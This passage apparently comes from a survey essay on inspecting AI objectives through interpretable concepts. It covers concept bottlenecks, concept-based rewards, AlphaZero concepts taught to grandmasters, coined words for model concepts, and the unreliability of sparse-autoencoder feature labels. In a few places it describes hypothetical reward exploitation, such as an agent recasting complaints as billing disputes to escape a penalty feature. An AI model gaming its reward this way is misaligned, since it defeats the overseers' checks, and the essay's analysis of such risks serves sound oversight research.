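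Reading digits separately was no longer enough for the models to identify them correctly when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Two of the three kinds of model scored above 98 percent on sums, but all three scored below 1 percent on the digits. The researchers tried labeling some of the digits, making the model reconstruct its input, and encouraging it to use all the digits equally often. No single method was sufficient, but combinations raised the digit score to between 96 and 99 percent for two kinds of model and to no more than 62 percent for the third. In a smaller task, learning sums and products together gave digit scores of at least 98 percent for all three.

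On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model without concept labels scored 71 percent on its decisions and 39 percent on its concepts. Adding the labels raised the concept score to 61 percent and lowered the decision score to 68 percent. Developers who compared the two versions only by their decision scores would have chosen the one with worse concepts.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) traces the problem to developers writing "pedestrian" in a rule and expecting the network to use the word as they do, although nothing in the training requires it. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes making a model less confident about concepts that a shortcut could affect, so that users know which ones to distrust. Inspectors can also look for examples where one concept is present without the other, such as a pedestrian at a green light,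 and check the network's output for each concept instead of its final decision.

### How much of a list people can check

Checking every concept this way takes effort, and people do it less accurately when the list is long. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 online workers to identify which of an explanation's concepts appeared in photographs. Participants recognized 71.7 percent of the concepts present when the explanation had 8 concepts and 56.8 percent when it had 32. Most preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts. Those who saw explanations with 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for those who saw example images, a small gain given how widely individual participants varied.

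The names on a list can also depend on how researchers produced it. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 neurons in a network by comparing their activations with labeled objects in photographs. They used two collections of photographs and got very different names for 60 of the neurons. For example, they named one neuron "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second. An inspector who saw only one list would have had no reason to doubt its names.

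Even a short and accurate list may not help people notice a model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of two or eight facts about each apartment. Some saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

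The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and about 250 in a fifth group that had no model. Those who saw a model with two facts and visible weights were best at predicting its output. They were not significantly more likely than other groups to follow its predictions, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes. A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results.

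The likely cause was too much information. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with visible weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. The participants were lay people with no particular reason to look for faults, and an inspector would be more suspicious. But inspectors could easily copy both changes by judging each case before they see the model's concepts and by having software mark the unusual cases.

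### Named concepts inside a reward

Some researchers have put named concepts into the reward. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, trained a network to match game moves with explanations, such as that a move blocks the opponent from winning. When the network finds such a concept in a move, the agent receives an extra reward, and people can later read the same explanation. In Connect 4, the agent needed about 200,000 fewer training steps to win as often as one without the extra rewards. The network chose the wrong explanation 13.9 percent of the time, but this did not noticeably slow the agent's learning. The agent was also rewarded for winning, which probably limited the effect of these errors.

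In studies with 75 participants for Connect 4 and 105 for Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, people played better after reading the explanations. In Lunar Lander, the explanations helped only when the researchers had filtered out the less urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps. Das and colleagues did not ask participants whether a concept deserved its reward, so we can't tell from these studies how often people would have caught a bad one.

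For language models, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, compute the reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁(*x*)*c*₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*₁₀(*x*)*c*₁₀(*x*, *y*)

The ten concepts *c* are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weights *w* depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a mathematics question than in a request for a poem. OpenAI's GPT-4o provided the training labels for the concept scores by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. Choosing the most informative comparisons to label improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing at random, and the model predicted overall preferences about equally well.

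People could review all ten concepts and lower the weight of any they disliked. But the model uses unrounded concept scores and learns them together with the preferences, and Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage under these conditions. The model's developers measured how accurately it predicts concepts and preferences, but both accuracies can be high even when scores leak. If the helpfulness score also reflected length, a language model trained on the reward would still learn to write longer answers even if inspectors set the weight of verbosity to zero.

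*reward-lens* (2026) looked for concepts in two finished reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. ArmoRM is an earlier model that also combines named qualities. For six concepts, the paper compared the direction that represents the concept in the model's activations with the direction that determines the reward. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the closest match was 0.34 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Adding more of the "agreement" direction to Skywork's activations steadily raised its reward, which an inspector would want to know before training an agent on it. The weak matches in ArmoRM may be natural for a model that combines many qualities, but they make its named list hard to confirm from its activations.

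A more direct check would adapt the test by Mahinpei and colleagues. Inspectors could predict people's preferences twice, once from the model's concept scores and once from careful human labels for the same concepts. If the scores predict preferences better than the labels do, the scores probably contain information about something outside the list of concepts.

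## Chess concepts from AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

People chose every concept in the Pong agent's bottleneck, so they already understood them. A capable system may also learn concepts that people lack, and an inspector would then have to judge a concept that is new to her. Researchers have tested part of this problem in chess, where programs have long been stronger than people. They extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

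### Concepts that people lack

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts*, asks what happens to people's values when a concept they have defined gains another dimension. Suppose the inhabitants of a flat world mark a rectangle as forbidden and then discover height. Their rule doesn't settle whether the forbidden area extends upward forever or whether someone may pass over it. Landowners faced this question when airplanes arrived, and courts and legislatures eventually limited ownership to a certain height. Inspectors from the flat world could have checked every case they could imagine and approved the rule without noticing that it didn't address height.

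Sotala suggests using old values to settle the new question. A physicist who learns that location is not fundamental in quantum mechanics still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because she wants to stay healthy and everyday physics predicts that the fall would injure her. An AI could likewise keep a reward defined over its old model of the world, and extend each concept in whichever way scored highest on that reward. People with different values would extend the same concept differently. For example, a landowner who cared most about control would have banned the airplanes. The approach also depends on the old reward being right, and Sotala had not worked it out rigorously.

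In *Concept Safety* (2015), Sotala also considers keeping an AI's concepts close to human ones from the start. Developers could train the AI so that a classifier fitted to human brain data would find the same groups of concepts inside it. A commenter, Jacob Cannell, expected the concepts to be similar anyway, because good learners approach the optimal way of organizing the data for a given task and dataset. Sotala replied that this assumes the brain is close to that optimum, which he doubted for evolutionarily recent skills such as abstract mathematics.

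AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

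### Extracting a concept

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, first released as a 2023 preprint, looked for concepts that motivate a whole plan. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, as concept activation vectors do for concepts that people have labeled. Such a concept should be more strongly present along the line of play that AlphaZero prefers than along the weaker lines it considered. For each plan, the software looks for a vector *v*, other than all zeros, that satisfies

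*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t* up to *T*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ stands for the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ for those at the same point in a weaker line, and *T* for the length of the lines. If the plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors could satisfy the inequality, so the software picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. It also compares the preferred line with several weaker ones that branch off at different moves, which makes it less likely that the vector fits only by chance.

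The method uses no human labels. To make finding unfamiliar concepts more likely, the researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo rating points, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61 percent against the weaker.

The researchers then kept only the candidates they could teach to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 percent of the time. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the same inequality holds between AlphaZero's preferred line and a weaker one. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

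Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They reached a level on the concept that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. They also did better than the other students on random positions, so the prototypes apparently taught them something general.

The other filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted basic patterns of activation from AlphaZero's games and from games between human grandmasters, then tried to rebuild *v* from *k* patterns of each kind:

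novelty = ‖*v* − *v*ₕ‖² − ‖*v* − *v*ₐ‖²

where *v*ₕ is the closest match built from the human games and *v*ₐ the closest match built from AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1 percent. Together the two filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, one of the researchers, adds that Lisa Schut, a former professional chess player, went through the remaining concepts by hand to remove any silly ones.

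A positive novelty score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people may still know it. The teachability filter also limits what the study can show about inspection. Some of the rejected candidates were familiar concepts or applied to only one position, but others may have been real concepts that the student could not learn. AlphaZero would still use those concepts, and they would be the hardest for an inspector to judge.

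### Four grandmasters

All four participants were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, and no two players received the same set of concepts. In the second, they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

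| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The changes in the last column are calculated from the counts; the paper gives the last two as 16 and 6.) Overall, the players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's solutions and 47 percent afterwards.

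The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. However, any whole-number changes that match these counts and this average give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker.

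The improvement may not have come from learning the concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have taught the players to expect strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who routinely look for such moves, but do not rule it out. All four grandmasters studied the concepts, so there was no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as some of the student networks did. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

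### Using, describing and judging a concept

The grandmasters may have learned to act on the concepts, but describing them was harder. One player went from zero to two correct answers out of four on a concept that the researchers illustrate with two puzzles. In the first puzzle, the player had moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the center. AlphaZero instead moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The sacrifice works because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and White would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

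In the second puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. They also mapped how the concept relates to known ones and found links to "space" and "recapture", but a player could not use these links to find the bishop move. Kim says she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand this one concept.

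An inspector also has to judge whether a system should pursue the concept, which the grandmasters did not have to do. They already knew that AlphaZero played better than they did, and their scores rose when they agreed with it. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a type of position, a player who learned its mistake would have received the same credit. Inspection depends on people's ability to disagree with a system when they should, but the study measured how well they can come to agree with it.

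In chess, a concept can be judged independently by whether it helps to win games. Kim chose chess partly for this reason and partly because ratings and tournaments show who the best human players are. She points out that even good doctors disagree, so in medicine it is unclear whom to teach. Most objectives are more like medicine than chess. If the support agent's network contained a nameless pattern that predicted good outcomes, inspectors could learn from examples to choose the same replies as the agent and still not know whether those replies were good for customers.

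Without such a standard, an inspector's sense that something is odd is hard to use. One grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural", but it was sound. An inspector who rejected everything unnatural would have blocked the queen sacrifice, and one who deferred to the stronger player would let its errors through. Researchers could use chess to test directly whether experts can tell sound concepts from flawed ones. They could mix AlphaZero's concepts with flawed ones, perhaps taken from a weaker version with a known blind spot, and ask grandmasters which to adopt. They could then use games to check how often the grandmasters were right.

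### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught concepts through examples, so they didn't have to describe them in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for them instead. They argue that a concept people and machines seem to share probably differs between them, and that a familiar name makes the difference easy to miss. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which they called the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has found yet. Inspectors could call the satisfaction detector's concept "satisfied-M" for the same reason.

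To give a language model a new word, developers add an entry to its vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents the word, called its embedding. Each training example contains a prompt *x* that uses the word, a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. Training finds the embedding *E* that minimizes the average loss

*L*(*x*, *y*₊, *y*₋)

which is low when the model favors the preferred response. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the word.

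Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. Two of their words conveyed human concepts to the model. One replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length. Gemma never met the requested length when the prompt used "ensure", but did so much more often with the new word. The other word was used to request varied answers. When Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, it kept choosing 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including the right number. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

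The third word is closest to what an inspector needs, because it was meant to convey one of Gemma's concepts to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word "good-M" on the best and worst of them. The model wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an extremely good-M tiramisu recipe. When asked for one that was extremely not good-M, it refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. The responses it had scored lowest were often refusals. Gemma gave "extremely good-M" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good-M" ones 3.2, so the word captured some of what Gemma scores highly. A person can learn about the concept by trying the word in different sentences, but the experiment measured only Gemma's outputs, not what anyone learned from them.

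Hewitt and colleagues answer several objections. They argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts, against the view that larger models will come to share human ones. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but a long description is awkward to reuse, whereas a word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also think a complete map of a network's circuits would not be enough, since biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still can't explain the worm. They concede that a word lets people refer to a concept before they understand it, and that new words don't solve the problem of checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, a philosophy paper, concludes that AI systems could have alien contents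 and that people could still find ways to communicate with them.

A model may be able to help define new words it has learned. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what the words meant. Its description of the word for incorrect answers included "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a description, they put it into a model's prompt and measured whether it produced the behavior the word stood for.

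Some descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but have a similar effect on a model. An inspector who read such a description would picture the wrong concept, even though the description had passed the check. A gate that relied on a model's own definitions would therefore also need to test whether people who read them can predict what the model will do.

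## Labeled features from sparse autoencoders

Been Kim's study of a single chess concept was too slow to repeat for everything a large network has learned. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts tens of thousands of candidate concepts, called features, from one layer of a language model, and a second language model can write a label for each. An inspector could read the labels and study only the few features she might admit to the objective. The safety of this approach depends on how much she can learn about a feature from its label.

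### How an SAE makes features

Inside a language model, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers *x*. Single numbers in this list rarely have one clear meaning. The usual explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few concepts at a time. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns *x* into a longer list of feature activations *z*, and its decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

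*z* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*

Here *E* is a table of weights, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ are the decoder's directions, one for each feature, and *b* and *c* are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimize

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activation, so the SAE keeps most features at zero. Some designs drop this penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations. In one set of experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, where *x* has 2,304 numbers. Each dictionary had 73,728 features, of which about 160 were active at a time.

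A feature therefore has two parts. Its row of *E* determines when it is active, and its direction *d* determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Labels usually describe only when a feature is active, so an inspector who reads "the customer is satisfied" doesn't learn what the agent would do if someone increased the feature's activation.

Searching for a feature that matches a concept also differs from naming a feature, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the paper's illustration, three features are active for tigers, but one of them is also active for cars. Engineers looking for a satisfaction feature could likewise find one that is active in every happy conversation and never learn where else it is active.

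### Writing and scoring a label

At a minute per feature, reading the top examples for one of these dictionaries would take more than 1,200 hours. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work for single neurons, and researchers now use versions of their method for SAEs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one built for that scale. The original procedure has four steps:

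1. Software collects texts that strongly activate the feature and records the activation at each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. A language model reads these texts with their activations and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model that sees only the description predicts the activations for other texts.
4. Software computes the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*.

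The correlation is the label's score:

*r* = Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²)

where *ā* and *s̄* are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure to images by dividing each photograph into 16 patches and having a model caption them. For one feature of an SAE trained on bird photographs, the language model wrote that it "primarily responds to green vegetation". This label scored 0.76, far above the SAE's average of about 0.35. Yet the examples the language model had read included a patch of blue sky and clouds with an activation of 6, while a patch of grass had only 5. An inspector who saw only the label and its score would not know that the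 label left out the sky.

Labels that are too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open labeling tools, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If "stop" occurs ten times in a 1,000-word text and the feature is active on five of them, the label "the word stop" wrongly predicts five activations, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.71 with the real activations. If the feature were part of an objective, those five errors could matter more than the 990 words on which the label correctly predicts no activation.

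When OpenAI announced the method, it warned that even high-scoring labels could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe a correlation. The labels also leave out the feature's effects. A neuron that is active on periods might prepare the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that fitted their labels and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

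Those were ordinary neurons, which are hard to label. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, neurons in one layer had an average score of 0.147. When the researchers adjusted random directions to raise the score, the average reached 0.718. SAE features usually get better labels than neurons, which supporters of SAEs take as a sign that SAEs find the network's real concepts.

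### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested this inference by preventing the method from learning and checking whether the results got worse, much as researchers had done with saliency maps. They trained three kinds of handicapped SAE. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the directions could move only slightly from those values. In the third, the encoder weights were fixed at random values, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and the decoder.

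The labels were scored with a simpler measure than correlation. A language model read a feature's label and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and judged which ones did. Its judgments were right 90 percent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 87 or 88 percent of the time for the SAE with a nearly random decoder.

They also ran two tests that did not use labels. In sparse probing, a classifier detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, using only the single most informative feature. Causal editing replaces some of the feature activations for one word with those for another. If the edit moves Paris to Japan, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table gives results for one SAE design and the share of the variation in *x* that each SAE reconstructed.

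| SAE | Variation reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly random decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the paper's main comparison, the best handicapped SAE for each test scored 0.87 against the fully trained SAE's 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single handicapped SAE did this well on all three tests. Across several layers, models and designs, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, but the margins were often small for a method that is supposed to find the network's concepts. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

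In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions that they had chosen themselves, so they could check whether SAEs found them. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs reconstructed about 71 percent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered directions were common ones. (When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent and the others found almost none, but TopK had no such advantage over its handicapped versions on real language models.)

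Someone who inspects every label may therefore miss most of the rarer concepts. For example, if few customers give up without saying so, the support agent's network may represent that behavior even though the SAE has no feature for it.

These results are weaker evidence on whether a particular label is correct. In the SAE with the nearly random decoder, the encoder was free to learn when each feature should be active, which is what a label describes. A label that is right for 88 percent of passages describes its feature fairly well, however the feature arose. The SAE with the random encoder is the harsher test of labels, and only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7. A good label can't establish that the network itself uses the concept, or that the feature's direction has the effect its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a criticism of how researchers evaluate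 SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

The 100 passages were also an easy test. The 50 that did not activate the feature were chosen at random, so few of them would have contained the word "stop", and the overly broad label would have passed. The experiments with image units had the same weakness.

### One neuron in three collections of text

If a feature does not correspond to anything the network uses, its label may fit only the texts that produced it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports labels of this kind for neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each collection of texts. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle on 15 September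 1940. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. An inspector who saw only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label that did not fit the others.

Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for a common pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14 percent of the random sets. However, they also found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated a random direction, which nobody had reason to think was meaningful. Across four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

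Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbors and therefore similar. Second, each collection of sentences covers its own small region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one collection differ from those in another. People also see patterns readily, which adds to the problem. One annotator reported patterns at nearly three times the rate of another.

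Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but only 1.9 percent in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

This experiment used neurons and whole sentences, and SAE features may well be more consistent. But automated labeling also relies on the top examples from whatever texts the researchers have. If a company labeled features using its own support conversations, its collection would be narrow, perhaps covering a few products in one style of writing. An easy test is to label the same features again using a different collection. If a feature's label changes, that is a good reason to hold the feature back. But an agent that optimizes for the feature will produce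 texts from outside both collections.

### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of increasing size on a small language model. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three narrower features replaced it. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a "satisfied" feature split in the same way, an inspector who approved one of the resulting features might be approving only satisfaction with refunds.

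Absorption is harder to notice, because it leaves a gap in a feature that otherwise looks correct. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". Let their directions *p* and *q* be perpendicular unit vectors, and let the network represent the word as *p* + *q*. Using both features gives a sparsity penalty of *λ*(1 + 1) = 2*λ*. The SAE can instead tilt the "short" feature to point along *p* + *q*, and use it alone with an activation of √2. The reconstruction is just as good, and the penalty falls to about 1.41*λ*. The S feature is now active on words that begin with S, except "short".

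*A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for such gaps in public SAEs for Gemma 2. It tested the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. It found more absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features. It also found splitting. For example, a classifier recognized the letter L much better from two features than from one.

A rare exception hardly lowers a label's score, but optimization may lead an agent to exploit it. Suppose the company penalizes its agent when a feature labeled "the fault remains" activates, but the feature stays inactive if the customer is also disputing a bill, because a billing-dispute feature has absorbed those cases. The agent could then avoid the penalty by turning technical complaints into billing disputes. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) generates new texts that should activate a feature and checks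 whether they do. Inspectors could run the same test on any feature they intend to approve.

Splitting may be less of a problem than it first seemed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that represent texts as lists of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs, then came back in still larger ones. Between 26 and 59 percent of features had matches in SAEs trained on different collections of text. Their theory is that SAEs recover the most common concepts first and rarer ones as they grow, which fits what Korznikov and colleagues saw in their artificial data. Inspectors could therefore place more trust in a feature that appears in SAEs of several sizes and in SAEs trained on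 several collections, though its label could still be wrong.

### People who check the labels

Language models do most of the labeling and scoring, so it matters whether people would reach the same judgments. For *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce splitting and absorption, three annotators repeated the model's task of predicting activations from labels for 30 features, and the model's predictions agreed with theirs 97.3 percent of the time. This suggests that a language model can stand in for people on this task, but not that the labels are good.

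Chiaburu and colleagues ran a user study to validate their method for images. Participants saw five photographs that strongly activated a feature, with a score on each patch, and wrote what they thought the feature detected. They then scored the patches of ten other photographs. The study covered only two features, one for tree branches and one for water, and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

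The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants who had given reasonably specific descriptions. For each photograph, they measured how well the participants and the language model predicted the feature's real activations. On the 14 photographs that allowed a comparison, people tended to do better where the model did better, with a correlation of 0.62 between the two accuracy measures (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The model predicted activations better than people did, with average correlations of 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Leaving out the other five participants makes sense for validating the method, but they are part of the result for an inspection gate, because they show that nearly a quarter of the inspectors could not say clearly what either feature detected, even though both features were among the most active.

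The same paper compared seven common measures of SAE quality, including the labeling score, across 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and image collection. Every SAE reconstructed its input well, but average labeling scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the measures correlated only weakly or moderately with one another, and none correlated strongly with the labeling score. Only three pairs had strong correlations, and two of those went the wrong way. For example, SAEs with fewer active features had more nearly duplicate directions, although the theory behind SAEs predicts fewer. (The number of active features barely varied within each design, so that result comes down to a comparison of three designs.)

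An SAE could also improve one score while lowering another. The monosemanticity score measures how similar a feature's most activating images are. For one vision model's final layer, this score was slightly lower for SAE features than for the original neurons (0.050 against 0.060), but the labeling score was higher (0.35 against 0.28). A developer who reports only one of these scores can make the same SAE look better or worse than the original neurons.

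People have also confirmed labels successfully. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read the labels of 30 features from a system that searches medical texts and judged whether given passages would activate them. Their averaged judgments had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth and were right for 27 of the 30 passages. People did much worse with most kinds of explanation for images. However, the features came from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result may not hold for typical labels.

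All three errors were passages that activated the feature when the experts had thought they would not, so a fifth of the 15 activating passages did not seem to fit the label. Such errors may do little harm in search, but they are the more dangerous kind in a reward, because an agent could earn the reward with texts that no one reading the label would expect to count.

Users can find such mismatches by testing a feature on their own examples. *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring SAE features, lets users enter a text and see whether it activates a feature. One user looking for superheroes found a promising feature, then saw that it was active for Harry Potter but not for Hercules. It apparently detected entertainment franchises. The top examples would probably not have shown this, since most superheroes belong to a franchise.

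### Finding concepts and acting on them

SAEs have also disappointed researchers who wanted to use features directly. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations. In one, classifiers built on SAE features were no better than classifiers built on the model's own activations in any setting tested across 113 tasks. In the other, asking a model to include a concept in its answer worked better than turning up the matching feature. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

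Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all come from acting on concepts that people had already chosen. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so it can't add information about a known concept, and people have other ways to detect or request one. SAEs are more useful when people don't yet know which concept they need. In one study, researchers used SAE features to find out what makes readers click on headlines, and got more statistically significant hypotheses than with other methods. In another, a model that had just written a line of verse ending in "grab it" already had an active feature for "rabbit", the word that would end the next line, which showed that the model was planning its rhyme in advance. People had a similar task in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which was to find features that went with a news classifier's predictions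 and errors.

Unreliable features can still help researchers discover concepts, because people can check the concepts without them. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can describe the concept in words, mark which texts contain it, and test whether it predicts the outcome, all without using the feature's activations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may also prove useful for known concepts, and cite some newer results suggesting this.

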